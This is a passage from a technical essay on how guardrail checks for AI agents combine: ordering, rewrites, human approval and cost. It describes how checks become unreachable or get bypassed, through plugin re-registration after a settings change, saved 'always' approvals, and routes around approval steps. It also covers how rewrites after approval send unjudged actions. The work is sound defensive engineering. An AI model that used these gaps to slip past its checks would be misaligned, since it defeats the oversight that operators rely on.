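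A developer could reconcile the two sections by applying 14.3 to errors that an outside engine reports in its result and 16.1 to unhandled exceptions. But the effect of a network failure would then depend on the connecting code. The agent may proceed if the code catches the failure and reports it as an error, but the toolkit blocks the action if the code lets the exception through. Setting the default to "deny" removes the difference when every outside engine fails. It doesn't help when one engine fails and the next allows the action, because the failed engine might have denied it.

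A person can also fail to answer. A Claude Code session that can't show a prompt blocks any call that needs approval unless a hook or another program approves it. Microsoft's draft is stricter, since its standard tool-call check denies every call when the setting that requires human approval is on. Both choices are safe, but a company that uses Check D at night needs someone on duty, or its customers won't get their statements until morning.

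### The statement email

In the running example, Rule A's "deny" is the strictest of the four verdicts, so the customer gets nothing. The other rows of the table assume that A's owner has exempted statements sent to the customer's own verified address.

| Situation | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| All four checks as written | The system blocks it |
| Rule A narrowed, system keeps only the strictest verdict | The customer gets the full statement if an employee agrees |
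| Rule A narrowed, system also keeps required edits | The customer gets a masked statement if an employee agrees |
| As in the previous row, but the fraud team's block also applies | The system blocks it |
| Rule A narrowed, Check C times out and fails open | The customer gets the full statement if an employee agrees |
| Rule A narrowed, Check C times out and fails closed | The system blocks it |

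Narrowing Rule A lets the email through without weakening the fraud block, and the billing team doesn't need to know that the block exists. Rule B doesn't affect any of these results. It would matter only in a system like Cedar, where the email needs at least one permit to go out.

Order still matters in one respect for the masked statement in the third row. Check C has to mask the number before the employee reviews the email, or the employee will approve a different message from the one the customer receives.

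## Checks that rewrite the action they judge

When a pipeline follows the strictest verdict, the order of the checks doesn't affect the result unless a check rewrites the action. If one does, the agent may carry out a rewritten action that no check has judged, even though an earlier check approved the original.

Suppose the billing team adds a template that puts the customer's full account number at the foot of every statement email. The agent drafts an email without the number, Rule A allows it, and the template then inserts the number. Each component worked as intended, but the company has sent a message that Rule A was meant to block. If the template had run first, Rule A would have blocked the email. The same can happen when a check replaces a suspect value with a stored one or changes a tool's arguments.

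### Commuting, termination and confluence

Two rewrites f and g commute if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) for every action x. Masking account numbers and masking phone numbers commute as long as no string of digits matches both patterns. Masking and shortening don't commute. Suppose Check C masks 16-digit account numbers and another check cuts emails off after 2,000 characters. If the cut comes first and splits an account number, it may leave ten digits, which no longer match C's pattern and so go out unmasked.

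A set of rewrites terminates if the software can't apply them forever. Check C and the billing template don't terminate if the software repeats them until neither changes anything, because the template inserts the number, C masks it, and the template inserts it again.

A set of rewrites is confluent if, whenever different orders produce different versions of an action, further rewriting can turn them into the same version. Rewrites that don't commute can still be confluent. Suppose C masks only numbers without spaces, and another check removes spaces from inside numbers. If each runs once and C runs first, C misses "1234 5678", the other check removes the space, and the email is sent with the full number. But if the software repeats both checks until nothing changes, C masks the number in the second round, and both orders produce the same masked email.

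Newman's lemma, which Max Newman proved in 1942, makes confluence easier to establish. If rewriting always terminates, and further rewriting can make the results of any two single rewrites of the same action identical, then every action has exactly one final version, whatever order the software uses. A designer can therefore examine pairs of rewrites instead of every possible sequence. The final version may still be unsafe, so a check still has to judge it.

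### Approving one order and placing another

Besanson studied rewriting in a simulated purchasing system, in which an agent proposes stock orders and three checks judge each one. The authority check controls who may order and the maximum value of an order. The resource check compares predicted cost and carbon emissions with a budget. The evidence check looks for faulty data, such as an out-of-date price, and can replace it with a value from a store of accepted records.

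Replacing a price changes the value of the order, so the authority check's verdict on the original order may no longer be right. Besanson calls this relation coupling. Let Gⱼ(a) be check j's verdict on action a, and let ρ be another check's rewrite. The two checks are coupled if, for some action that could reach execution,

Gⱼ(a) ≠ Gⱼ(ρ(a))

A designer can map these relations by drawing an arrow from each rewriting check to every check whose verdict it can change. In the purchasing system, arrows run from the evidence check to the authority check and the resource check.

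In a single pass, all three checks judge the original order once. One of the simulated orders went as follows:

1. At the faulty price, the order was worth 31.06. The cap was 35.54, so the authority check allowed it.
2. The evidence check replaced the faulty price.
3. At the corrected price, the order was worth 40.02. The system placed it anyway, because no check had compared the new value with the cap.

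When the checks ran again on the corrected order, the authority check held it. If the faulty price is too high, a single pass can make the opposite mistake and block an order that would be under the cap once corrected.

In one run of 10,164 decisions, the single pass let through 239 orders that exceeded the cap. Over 30 runs with different random seeds, a single pass and a second round of checks diverged in this way on a mean of 207.5 decisions per run (95% confidence interval 201.3 to 213.7). On about 191 more decisions per run, they differed only in the label on the verdict.

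These figures demonstrate the mechanism, but they don't measure how often it causes failures in working systems, and Besanson makes no claim about that. Besanson built the scenario to provoke the failure. In the decisions listed individually, the cap is halfway between the order's values before and after correction, so any correction that raises the value takes the order over the cap. The total therefore depends largely on how many faulty prices the simulation contains. The sales data come from a public retail dataset, but the metadata and the faults are synthetic, and the simulation didn't use a language model.

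### Rewriting first, then running every check again

Besanson's remedy is to finish all rewriting before collecting the verdicts that count:

1. Run the evidence check. If it replaces a value, recalculate everything that depends on that value, such as the order's total and its predicted cost.
2. If the corrected order is over budget and the resource check can reduce quantities, reduce the order to the largest quantity that fits, then recalculate again.
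3. Run every check, including the evidence check, on the resulting order.
4. Follow the strictest verdict from step 3.

The system also logs the values before and after each rewrite and the order in which the rewrites ran.

This works because every check evaluates the exact order the system will place, and any failed check holds it. In all 30 runs, a later audit found no executed order that violated any check. The protocol also never held an order that was clean, authorized and within budget.

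The guarantee rests on seven assumptions:

- Each check always gives the same verdict on the same action in the same circumstances.
- The number of rewrites has a limit.
- Replacing a value twice has the same effect as replacing it once.
- The evidence check accepts the replacement values it supplies.
- The system recalculates every value that depends on a rewrite.
- Every applicable check runs again on the final version.
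- Nothing relevant changes between the final checks and execution.

Agents can easily violate some of these conditions. If a model judge's answers vary, its approval in step 3 shows only that it allowed the email once. If an employee takes three hours to approve an email, the customer's address may no longer be verified by then, so the system should check the address again before sending.

The assumption about repeated replacement is reasonable for Check C, because a masked number no longer matches the check's pattern. It is much less reasonable for a language model that rewrites emails to remove sensitive details, since the model may make a new change every time. A system that uses such a model needs a limit on the number of rounds, and it should deny the action if the model still makes a change in the last round.

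Besanson shows that running each check once is safe if the rewrites never change the other checks' verdicts on the actions the system executes. For example, masking an account number in the body of an email can't affect a check that reads only the recipient's address. But a company can rely on this only if it knows everything each check reads. Besanson recommends running every check again if the map of which checks affect each other is incomplete or keeps changing. That will usually be the case with a model judge, which reads the whole email and may react to any change in it.

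### When two rewrites give different results

In the simulation's weekly ordering process, the resource check can reduce an order's quantity instead of blocking the order. The system then has two rewrites, correcting the price and reducing the quantity, and the result can depend on which happens first.

Suppose the agent orders 10 units at a faulty price of 5. The correct price is 10 and the cost budget is 60.

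| Sequence | What happens | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the price, then reduce the quantity | At the correct price, 10 units cost 100, so the system reduces the quantity | 5 units, worth 50 |
| Reduce the quantity, then correct the price | At the faulty price, 10 units cost 50, so the system leaves the quantity alone | 10 units, worth 100 |

The second sequence exceeds the budget by 40. (In the first, the cost budget would have paid for six units, so the carbon budget must have been the tighter limit.)

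Besanson tested both sequences on a grid of 243 cases, covering every combination of three values for each of five inputs. The results differed in 86 of these cases (about 35%) and in 150 of 200 random cases that weren't on the grid. These rates depend on the ranges of numbers tested, so they aren't estimates for real systems, but they show that the disagreement isn't limited to a few particular values.

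A final round of checks would catch the order worth 100, but the system would then have to block it or reduce it again. Correcting the price first produces a usable order for five units straight away. A bad sequence of rewrites needn't be dangerous if every check runs again afterwards, but the system may still block an action that a better sequence would have made usable.

Besanson argues that when rewrites don't commute, their order is part of the company's policy, so the company should specify it, version it and be able to audit it. This is sensible, but a fixed order may not be enough for three or more rewrites, because a later rewrite can make an earlier one necessary again. Besanson leaves termination and confluence in such systems as open problems.

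Running every check again also doesn't help if a rewrite inserts a wrong value that no check can detect. The evidence check stores prices it has accepted. If it accepts a plausible but wrong price, it can later use that price to "correct" another order. In the daily ordering process, this happened 14.7 times per run on average. Besanson reduced the average to 0.2 by storing a price only after three consecutive consistent readings, or to 1.8 by using the median of three values.

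The remedies helped less consistently in the weekly process, where the average was only 1.8 bad corrections before they were applied. The test required an improvement in every run, which was impossible because some runs had no bad corrections to begin with. A support agent could have the same problem if it fills in missing addresses from its memory of earlier conversations.

### What earlier research guarantees

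Security researchers had already developed models of monitors that change a program's behaviour. One such model, the edit automaton, can end a program's sequence of actions early, suppress individual actions or insert new ones. It describes a single monitor, and doesn't by itself specify what should happen when two monitors edit the same sequence.

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2005), in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, turned this idea into a working system for combining policies on Java programs. When a program attempts a sensitive action, each policy can treat it as irrelevant, allow it, insert other code first, replace the action with a return value, raise an exception or halt the program. Polymer can combine two policies as follows:

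1. If either policy inserts code, the inserted code runs first, with the first policy's insertions ahead of the second's. Polymer checks the inserted actions too, then asks the policies about the original action again.
2. If neither inserts code, the stricter response applies.
3. If both replace the action but supply different values, Polymer raises an exception and uses neither value.

The last rule would be a good default for agents. If two checks produce different versions of an email, each version may fail the other check, so the system should hold the email or combine the edits and check the result.

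Polymer anticipated part of Besanson's protocol by querying policies again after an insertion, but it doesn't guarantee that the order of policies is irrelevant. Bauer and colleagues point out that one policy's insertions may cause another to halt a program it would otherwise have allowed. A policy can also loop forever if it responds to an action by inserting the same action, unless its author adds a filter to prevent this. The property Bauer and colleagues proved is type safety, which protects the monitor's own code and data from the program it monitors.

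In a test on an email client with about 50,000 lines of code, Polymer correctly enforced a policy of about 1,800 lines without any changes to the client's source code. One part of the policy prompted the user to confirm the recipients of outgoing mail, sent a blind copy to a backup address and added contact details to the text.

Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited*, proved stronger results for monitors that can delay events but can't change them. Each monitor releases the longest initial part of a sequence that satisfies its property and holds back the rest. The results cover regular properties, meaning those a finite-state machine can check.

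Two such monitors can run in parallel, each receiving the original sequence, with events released only when both agree. This always has the same effect as one monitor that enforces both properties. They can also run in series, with the second receiving only what the first releases. This works if the first monitor's property is a safety property, meaning that whenever a sequence satisfies it, every prefix of that sequence does too.

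The condition matters if, for example, one monitor requires messages to go out in pairs, each statement followed by an audit notice, and the next requires batches of three. After four messages, the first monitor releases all four but the second passes on only three, so the second statement goes out without its notice. A rule such as "never email an unverified address" doesn't have this problem, because holding back later messages can't cause a violation. But the guarantee fails even for this rule if Check C is in the chain, because C changes messages instead of delaying them.

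In the early 1990s, the database researchers Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein developed tests for rules that a database runs automatically after an update, where one rule can change what another reads. The rules are certain to stop eventually if no rule can trigger itself, directly or through other rules. If, in addition, any two rules that the database could run in either order give the same result both ways, including any further rules they trigger, the final data don't depend on the order. A set of rules can fail these tests and still be harmless. Check C and the billing template fail the first test because each triggers the other.

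### NeMo Relay, Crush and Claude Code

NeMo Relay is NVIDIA's software for managing an agent's tool and model calls. According to *Middleware*, a documentation page for the 0.3.0 beta, NeMo Relay runs the checks that can block a call before the components that rewrite the request. This avoids rewriting requests that will fail anyway, but it also means that the blocking checks judge the original request while the tool receives the rewritten one. NVIDIA lists adding information to a tool's arguments as one use for these rewrites, so the billing template could be added during the rewrite, after Rule A has approved the email.

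A developer can fix this by adding another check as an "execution intercept", a wrapper around the call itself. These wrappers run after the request has been rewritten, and they can replace the call instead of making it. Since a wrapper can also change the request, the check should be the innermost wrapper.

NeMo Relay also has "sanitize" guardrails, which change only what the software records in its event log. They are easy to mistake for masking checks. If a developer implements Check C as one of these guardrails, the log will show a masked number, but the customer will receive the full one.

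Crush, an open-source coding agent, runs its hooks in parallel and gives each one the original tool input. Crush's *Hooks* explains that Crush waits for all of them, blocks the call if any hook denies it, and otherwise merges their changes in the order of the configuration file. If two hooks change the same field, the later one in the file wins. This makes the result predictable, but it can undo a safety edit. Suppose one hook masks account numbers in the body of an email and the next masks phone numbers. The second hook works from the original body, so the email is sent with the account numbers unmasked.

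If two hooks change different fields, Crush keeps both changes, unless the fields belong to the same nested object, which Crush replaces as a whole. Combining an approval with a rewrite is riskier. If one hook approves a harmless command and another rewrites it, Crush skips the permission prompt and runs the rewritten command, even though the approving hook received only the original.

Claude Code's hooks also run in parallel. According to Anthropic's guide, if several hooks rewrite the same call before the tool runs, the last one to finish takes effect. The result can therefore vary between runs, depending on how fast each script finishes. Two hooks can interfere even if they edit different fields, because each hook's output replaces the whole input. Crush merges the changes instead. Anthropic advises against having more than one hook modify the same tool's input. A company that needs several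 edits can put them in one script, which also lets it choose their order.

A rewriting hook may also cover less than its author expects. In Claude Code, a hook that matches only the Bash tool also runs on shell commands that the agent starts with the Monitor tool. It can block those commands or ask the user about them, but Anthropic states that its rewrites have no effect on them. A hook that removes passwords from shell commands would therefore leave passwords in commands started through Monitor, unless its matcher also includes Monitor.

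Claude Code comes closest to Besanson's protocol in its auto mode, in which a classifier reviews calls that would otherwise need the user's permission. A server reviews the input the model wrote, so if a hook then changes that input, Claude Code may deny the changed call. The model can then submit the changed version for review. If it repeats that version exactly in its next response, the hooks still run and can deny the call or ask the user, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so the call that runs is the one the server reviewed.

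This protection has gaps. In interactive terminal sessions and some others, certain hooks can change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial. Anthropic's server does the second review, and a company's own hooks don't run again within the original call to check each other's rewrites. A company that wants Rule A to check masked emails in Claude Code should put C and A in the same script, with C first.

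### The statement email with masking before and after Rule A

In the running example, the original email contains an account number, which Rule A denies and Check C masks. The table assumes that a masked number no longer matches Rule A's pattern and that the system follows the strictest verdict. Each check receives the latest version of the email, except in the third row.

| Procedure | Version that Rule A judges last | What happens to the email |
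|---|---|---|
| A, then C, then D | Original | The system blocks it |
| C, then A, then D | Masked | The customer gets a masked statement if an employee agrees |
| A and C in parallel on the original | Original | The system blocks it |
| C, then A, then the billing template, then D | Masked | The customer gets the full number if an employee agrees |
| C, then the billing template, then every check again | With the full number restored | The system blocks it |

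With only A and C, running A first is inconvenient but safe, because A blocks emails for content that C would have removed. Running C first is better because the customer gets a statement and A can check C's output. If C misses a number in an attachment and A scans attachments, A blocks the email.

Running C first gives C's owner some influence over Rule A. If C leaves the last four digits visible and A's pattern ignores them, the system will send those digits, even if Rule A's owner wanted to keep them private too. The two owners should therefore agree on what counts as adequate masking.

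The billing template is more dangerous than C because it adds information that Rule A would deny. In the fourth row, only the employee can catch the account number, and an employee who knows that the company masks these numbers may not look for it. If any component changes the email after an employee approves it, the system should discard the approval and run the checks again.

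## Checks that end the chain before others run

An employee's approval can cause trouble even if nothing changes the email afterwards. Suppose Check D, the human approval, runs before the other checks, and the software treats an approval as final. The employee reads the statement email, finds nothing wrong and clicks "approve", and the customer gets the full account number. Rule A would have blocked the email and Check C would have masked the number, but neither ran. The fraud team's block wouldn't have run either, so a thief who had taken over the account could have received the statement.

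A check is reachable for an action if the software runs it before carrying out that action. A company can install a check, switch it on and test it successfully, and the check may still be unreachable for some of the agent's actions. There are three causes:

- *An earlier check ends the chain*, as Check D does above.
- *A saved approval makes the request ineligible for review.* If an employee once clicked "always allow", a reviewer that handles only unapproved requests will skip later ones.
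- *The action takes a route that doesn't include the check.*

Ending the chain early is usually safe if the verdict is a deny, because the action doesn't happen. WSO2's *Policy execution order* describes a gateway between applications and language models where any policy can return an immediate response. The gateway then skips the remaining policies and doesn't forward the request. Google's *Plugins* describes similar behavior in its Agent Development Kit. If a plugin returns a value, the software skips the later plugins and the model or tool call. However, a plugin can return a stored answer that the later plugins haven't checked. The main danger is in designs where an allow ends the chain, as in any first-match list.

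### How a settings change cut off a policy check

In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) found all three causes in released software. A harness is the software around an agent's model that runs its tools and checks. They studied five harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Pi and Deep Agents. Their main sample was fourteen independently written plugins, eleven for DeepSeek Harness and three for OpenCode. They read the source code of all fourteen and ran ten of them.

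In matched comparisons, the researchers kept the task and policy the same and changed either the arrangement of the checks or one routine operation, such as editing a setting. They scripted the model's actions in most runs and the human operator's answers in all of them. They chose the cases to cover different designs, so the results show that these failures occur in particular versions, but not how common they are.

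The main case involves two plugins for DeepSeek Harness, a developer preview from DeepSeek. One plugin sends tool calls to a policy service, and the other asks the user to approve edits. The harness runs plugins in the order they registered and stops when one responds without passing the call on, as the approval plugin does.

The policy plugin has an observe mode, for trying out a policy, and an enforce mode. Xia and colleagues arranged for it to register first and confirmed that the policy service evaluated an edit in observe mode. They then made the documented switch to enforce mode:

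1. The harness discarded the running policy plugin and created a new one with the new setting.
2. The new plugin registered last, behind the approval plugin.
3. The agent proposed five edits. The policy would have blocked one, allowed two and sent two to a person.
4. The approval plugin asked the operator about the edits, and each answer ended the chain. The policy service evaluated none of the five.
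5. The operator approved the prohibited edit, and the harness carried it out.

Coverage therefore fell from one of one edits to none of five, just when the policy was supposed to take effect.

The harness gave no warning. Both plugins were active, and the policy plugin still blocked a prohibited read because the approval plugin handled only edits. When five live language models chose their own actions, they made 28 reads and 28 edits, and the policy service evaluated all the reads but none of the edits. A company that tested its policy with a prohibited read would have concluded that everything worked.

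The agent's work didn't reveal the problem either. In a programming task, one model's code passed all 390 existing tests whether or not the policy check was reachable. The policy service had records of all 44 of the model's relevant tool calls when the check was reachable, and of none of the 19 when it wasn't.

Turning the approval plugin off and on again moved it to the end of the chain, and the policy service then evaluated all five edits. The next mode switch undid the fix. Two computers with the same plugins and settings can apply the policy differently because their administrators toggled plugins or switched modes in a different order.

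The order in which the plugins registered was also a cause. In all 24 ordinary starts for which the researchers recorded the order, the approval plugin registered first, even though the configuration file listed the policy plugin first. So with this pair, the policy service wouldn't normally have evaluated edits, and the switch undid a correction that someone had to make by hand.

Other plugins could cause the same failure. Six of the eleven DeepSeek Harness plugins contain code that can end the chain when it asks for approval. The researchers also replaced the policy plugin with one alternative and the approval plugin with another, and coverage failed in both cases.

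### Repairs that worked, and repairs that worked once

The researchers tried several ways to keep the policy check reachable. The table shows whether the policy service evaluated the agent's edits after a fresh start and after the switch to enforce mode.

| Change | After a fresh start | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Ask the user after all the plugins have run | Yes | Yes |
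| Always register the policy plugin at the front | Yes | Yes |
| Make the approval plugin wait for the policy plugin to register | Yes | Yes |
| Use an approval plugin that passes approved calls on | Yes | Yes |
| Change the mode without replacing the running plugin | No | Yes, if the policy plugin was already first |
| Package the policy plugin as a single module | Yes | No |

Each of the last two repairs fixes one cause of the bad order and leaves the other in place. A developer who tested only the operation that led to the complaint would have released either repair.

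The four successful changes have conditions too. Asking the user last relies on the harness's own approval question, which required a non-default read-only mode in the tests. In that mode, the models had to request wider permission even for edits that the policy allowed. Putting the policy plugin at the front of the chain may fail if another plugin also puts itself there. Xia and colleagues didn't test this case. The approval plugin that passes approved calls on still ends the chain when it denies a call, which is safe but leaves the policy service with no record of that call.

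A check can also run without the facts it needs. Airlock, another DeepSeek Harness plugin, labels information by how far the agent should trust its source. The researchers added a rule that made Airlock deny edits while the agent was using an untrusted source. But Airlock kept its labels in memory, so when the researchers changed where it wrote its logs, the harness replaced the plugin and the labels disappeared. The agent could then make an edit that Airlock should have blocked.

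Airlock also lost track of some sources when the harness shortened a long conversation, because the harness had changed the format of its records. One repair added support for the new format, which worked until the next settings change replaced the plugin. A second repair rebuilt the labels from the conversation history before every decision, and it kept working after both shortening and settings changes. However, it failed 41 of Airlock's 390 tests because the simulated harness in those tests lacked a feature that the repair used.

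### A declared order

DeepSeek Harness's order depends on when each plugin finishes loading, while WSO2's gateway has a documented order based on where a company attaches each policy. WSO2's *Guardrail execution order* describes two chains. The proxy chain holds policies for the whole organization, and the provider chain holds policies for a particular model provider, such as those for the login details it requires.

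| Direction | Order of the chains | Order within each chain |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | Proxy, then provider | First policy to last |
| Answer from the model | Provider, then proxy | Last policy to first |

The first policy checks the request first and the answer last, as in LangChain's middleware. This makes the order easy to predict, but the provider chain can still change a request after it has passed the organization's policies, as NeMo Relay's rewrites can.

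WSO2's account of streaming is inconsistent. When a model sends its answer in pieces, WSO2 puts the proxy chain first, as it does for requests, but elsewhere it gives the reverse order for answers. A company that relies on the proxy chain for the final check should test the order before turning on streaming.

LangChain determines the order of middleware only from the developer's list. CopilotKit's *Guardrails & DLP*, a guide to using LangChain's middleware, points out that a middleware can't declare that it must run before another. If a developer mistakenly puts an approval step above a policy check, LangChain has no declared requirement to check the list against.

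### Saved approvals

Xia and colleagues made a policy check in OpenCode unreachable without changing the order of the checks. The check was Permission Reviewer, a plugin that applies a policy to requests that still need the user's approval. At first it evaluated every edit. Then the user answered one request with "always", which saved a rule allowing edits to any file. When the agent proposed a prohibited edit, OpenCode carried it out without a policy decision.

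This happened in all four runs where the operator answered "always". In two control runs the operator answered "once", and the plugin evaluated every later edit. The failure occurred with all five live models, and deleting the saved rule fixed it.

Permission Reviewer worked as documented, reviewing only requests that need approval. The mistake was relying on it as the only policy check. Users may also approve more than they intend, because the tool making the request determines how much an "always" answer covers. According to OpenCode, the saved rule lasts for the whole project, and some tools propose a pattern that matches everything.

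OpenCode's configured deny rules override saved approvals, but the prohibition in this test was in a separate policy service. A company can copy absolute bans into OpenCode's configuration if it can express them as file name or command patterns. It can't do this for bans that depend on judgment, such as a ban on emails that reveal too much about a customer.

Xia and colleagues also tested a published plugin called ACP, which checks each call just before the tool runs. It evaluated every edit despite the saved rule and stopped the prohibited one. But when the policy required a person to decide, the edit went ahead without a new approval prompt. The researchers had to modify the plugin to make the prompt appear again.

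Claude Code did better in a smaller test. After the operator saved an allow rule, a hook still evaluated both of the agent's shell commands and blocked a destructive one.

### What "the policy check worked" can mean

Whether a repair is good enough depends on what the company wants from its policy check. Xia and colleagues separate three requirements, each stricter than the one before:

1. *No prohibited action takes effect.* A deny rule in Claude Code's own settings can achieve this without consulting the company's policy service at all.
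2. *The policy decides before any action executes, and the software obeys its denials.* The researchers met this requirement in DeepSeek Harness by adding a policy check after the plugin chain. It stopped every prohibited edit, but evaluated only four of six, because the operator had already rejected the other two.
3. *The policy evaluates every proposed action*, including those that another check rejects. Asking the user after all the plugins had run met this requirement.

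The second requirement is enough for everyday protection. The first is hard to rely on, because a test in which nothing bad happens doesn't show whether the policy or another check caught the problem. If it was the other check, the protection disappears when someone removes that check.

The third is a choice the researchers made for their study, and many companies won't need it. It matters when a company is testing a policy in observe mode to learn how often the policy would block something. If employees review emails first and reject the worst ones, the policy service evaluates only the rest, so the policy appears to be rarely needed.

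### Routes that don't include the check

The third cause appeared in Deep Agents, an agent harness from LangChain. One form of human approval covers all of a turn's tool calls in a single request and records a rejection as a message. A later routing step reads the message and holds back the rejected call. Another form applies the person's answer when each tool runs.

Both forms of the check worked on the normal route. When another component sent calls directly to the tools, the first form, which ran at an earlier step, failed in four of six runs. Three calls ran before anyone was asked to approve them, and one ran after the operator had rejected it. The second form, which ran next to the tool, worked in all nine runs, including six on the direct route. A check is therefore safer next to the tool than at an earlier step that the software may skip.

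OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the same advice for its Agents SDK. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the first agent hands the statement request to a second agent, which emails the customer, and a third agent then writes the reply, neither kind of guardrail checks the second agent.

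Some software blocks tool calls it can't check. One example is Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tool for evaluating language models. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* explains that a model provider may call remote tools itself, so Inspect can't submit those calls for approval. If an approval policy is active, Inspect raises an error instead of letting the provider use the tools.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to measure how much of an agent's activity different checks cover. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can have an effect, and eight designs for placing checks. An action is "checked" if it passes through the check, "prevented" if something else, such as a network restriction, blocks its route, and "bypassed" if neither happens. The table shows how many paths each of four designs should always check, according to their analysis.

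| Where the check is | Paths always checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A gateway in front of remote tools | 1 |
| A gateway that also handles local tools, with direct network access blocked | 3 |
| Inside the harness | 5 |
| In the operating system's kernel | 13 |

Five paths bypass every design except the kernel-level one. Broadly, they involve work that the harness doesn't handle as an ordinary tool call, or that happens outside the call it approved. Adding a gateway to a harness doesn't help, because this work passes through neither the harness's check nor the gateway's.

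Toyoda and colleagues then ran all eight designs with a fixed set of 15 actions and compared each check's records with what a separate kernel sensor observed. With checks in the harness and at a gateway, the system checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions. The kernel-level product they tested checked seven of those eight but missed all seven tool calls, because it monitored only certain kinds of event. Together, the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

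A kernel-level check can identify which file or network address a program uses, but not which tool the agent called or what an email contains. Rule A couldn't run at that level because it has to search the message for an account number. A kernel-level check could still stop programs from contacting an unapproved server.

The 15 measured actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis is untested. An action counted as "checked" was also not necessarily judged correctly. Toyoda and colleagues seem to be wrong in one example, which lists Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files under a path that checks inside a harness miss. Anthropic documents permission rules that cover those tools.

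Before each measurement, their test software attempts an action that the policy must deny, and it continues only if the check blocks the action and records the denial. A company could do the same after every restart or settings change. The test has to use the same kind of action the company wants to control. In DeepSeek Harness, a test that used a forbidden read would have passed while edits went unchecked.

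### Where to put human approval

The DeepSeek Harness case suggests that human approval should come last, after the automatic checks have run, so that an approval can't skip them. Employees then don't spend time on actions that a rule would deny anyway, and they can review the final wording.

For agents that do authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that software first compare the proposed action with the agreed scope and that a separate reviewer examine it. The system should deny prohibited actions and ask a person only about ambiguous or high-risk ones. A sample policy from UK AISI also puts the person last, after an automatic approver that can allow a command, reject it or "escalate" it to the next approver.

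But earlier checks can also keep a call from reaching the person at the end of the chain. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a developer can supply a function that asks a user for approval, which comes after hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules. If an allow rule covers the email tool, the function normally never runs for emails. Anthropic warns developers about this, and its TypeScript SDK prints a warning for two common configurations, but it doesn't check allow rules in settings files. A check that has to run on every call belongs in a hook.

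There are also reasons to ask a person first. Approval may take hours (OpenAI's SDK can store a paused run and resume it later), and automatic checks that run afterward can use current facts and cover any edits the person made. An employee who knows that every automatic check has passed may also read less carefully. If the model judge belongs to another company, asking the employee first avoids sending that company customer data from emails the employee would reject.

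The order also affects what a company learns about its checks. If the automatic checks run first and deny an email, no employee considers whether the denial was a mistake. If employees review emails first and their rejections end the chain, the company doesn't find out whether the automatic checks would have caught the same emails.

Most of the reasons for asking first support running automatic checks after the approval, and a system can run them both before and after. It should treat the approval as one verdict among several, so that a later denial still blocks the action. OpenClaw, another agent harness, does part of this. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, a request for approval locks the tool's parameters, so later hooks can block the call but can't change what the person approved. However, each hook receives the original parameters, as in Crush, so a later hook may check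 different parameters from the ones the person approved.

The table returns to the statement email with Check D first, and shows what happens if the employee approves it.

| Effect of the approval | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| It ends the chain | The customer gets the full statement |
| It passes the email on | Rule A blocks it |
| It passes the email on, and Rule A exempts customers' own statements | Check C masks the number, so the customer gets a version that the employee hasn't reviewed |
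| It ends the chain, and the employee chose "always allow" | The customer gets the full statement, and later statements may go out without any review |

In the second row, the employee wastes their time, because Rule A would have blocked the email whatever they decided. The company can avoid both this and the unreviewed version in the third row by running Check C and Rule A before Check D. It would then run Rule A again just before sending the email, in case the customer's address is no longer verified.

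## Running order, cost and false alarms

The order of the checks can't change the decision if any deny blocks the action, no allow ends the chain and no check rewrites anything. Order still affects how long the agent waits and how much the company pays, because once a check blocks an action, the later checks don't have to run.

### The cheapest order

Let check i cost cᵢ, in time or money, and block an action with probability qᵢ. If the checks' verdicts are independent, the average cost of running three checks in order is

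c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)c₃

The lowest-cost order runs the checks by increasing cᵢ/qᵢ, each check's cost divided by its probability of blocking. The review *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) credits this rule to a 1972 paper by R. Butterworth on testing systems for faults.

Swapping two neighbouring checks proves the rule. Suppose an action reaches the pair i and j with probability P.

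- With i first, the pair costs P(cᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)cⱼ) on average.
- With j first, the pair costs P(cⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)cᵢ) on average.

Putting i first lowers the expected cost when qⱼcᵢ < qᵢcⱼ, or equivalently when cᵢ/qᵢ < cⱼ/qⱼ. The order of i and j doesn't affect the other checks, because an action passes both with probability (1 − qᵢ)(1 − qⱼ) either way. Any list that isn't sorted by this ratio has two neighbours in the wrong order, so a developer can keep swapping such pairs, lowering the expected cost each time, until the list is sorted.

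The following numbers are invented:

| Check | Time | Share of actions it blocks | Time ÷ probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 1 ms | 2% | 50 |
| Classifier | 50 ms | 5% | 1,000 |
| Model judge | 900 ms | 6% | 15,000 |

The best order is filter, classifier, judge, which takes 1 + 0.98 × 50 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 900 ≈ 888 ms on average. The reverse order takes about 948 ms. The saving is only 6% because 87.5% of actions pass all three checks, which takes 951 ms in any order. If every check blocked half of the actions it received, the best order would take 251 ms and the reverse 925 ms.

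Nearly all the time saved comes from putting the judge last. Swapping the filter and the classifier adds less than 1 ms. A sample configuration in agentgateway's *Multi-layered guardrails* follows the same principle, with text patterns first, then a moderation model, then the company's own check. To save time, an employee who takes 30 seconds to review an email should come after the filter, classifier and judge, because their ratio would be 30,000 even if they rejected every email.

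When checks overlap, the relevant probability is the chance that a check blocks an action every earlier check has allowed. Suppose the company adds a second classifier that takes 60 ms and blocks exactly the same actions as the first. Its own ratio is 1,200, so the simple rule puts it before the judge. But it never blocks anything the first classifier allows, so it only adds delay.

Even the first classifier may not save time. It takes 50 ms per action and saves an average of 45 ms by blocking 5% of actions before they reach the judge. If the judge would have blocked the same actions, the company could remove the classifier and get the same decisions slightly faster. If the judge would have missed some of them, the classifier is worth keeping for safety.

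Ünlüyurt's review reports that finding the best order for dependent checks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. This matters little for most agents, since five checks have only 120 possible orders. A company can calculate the average cost of each order from its logs if it sometimes runs every check on an action instead of stopping at the first block.

### Running the checks at the same time

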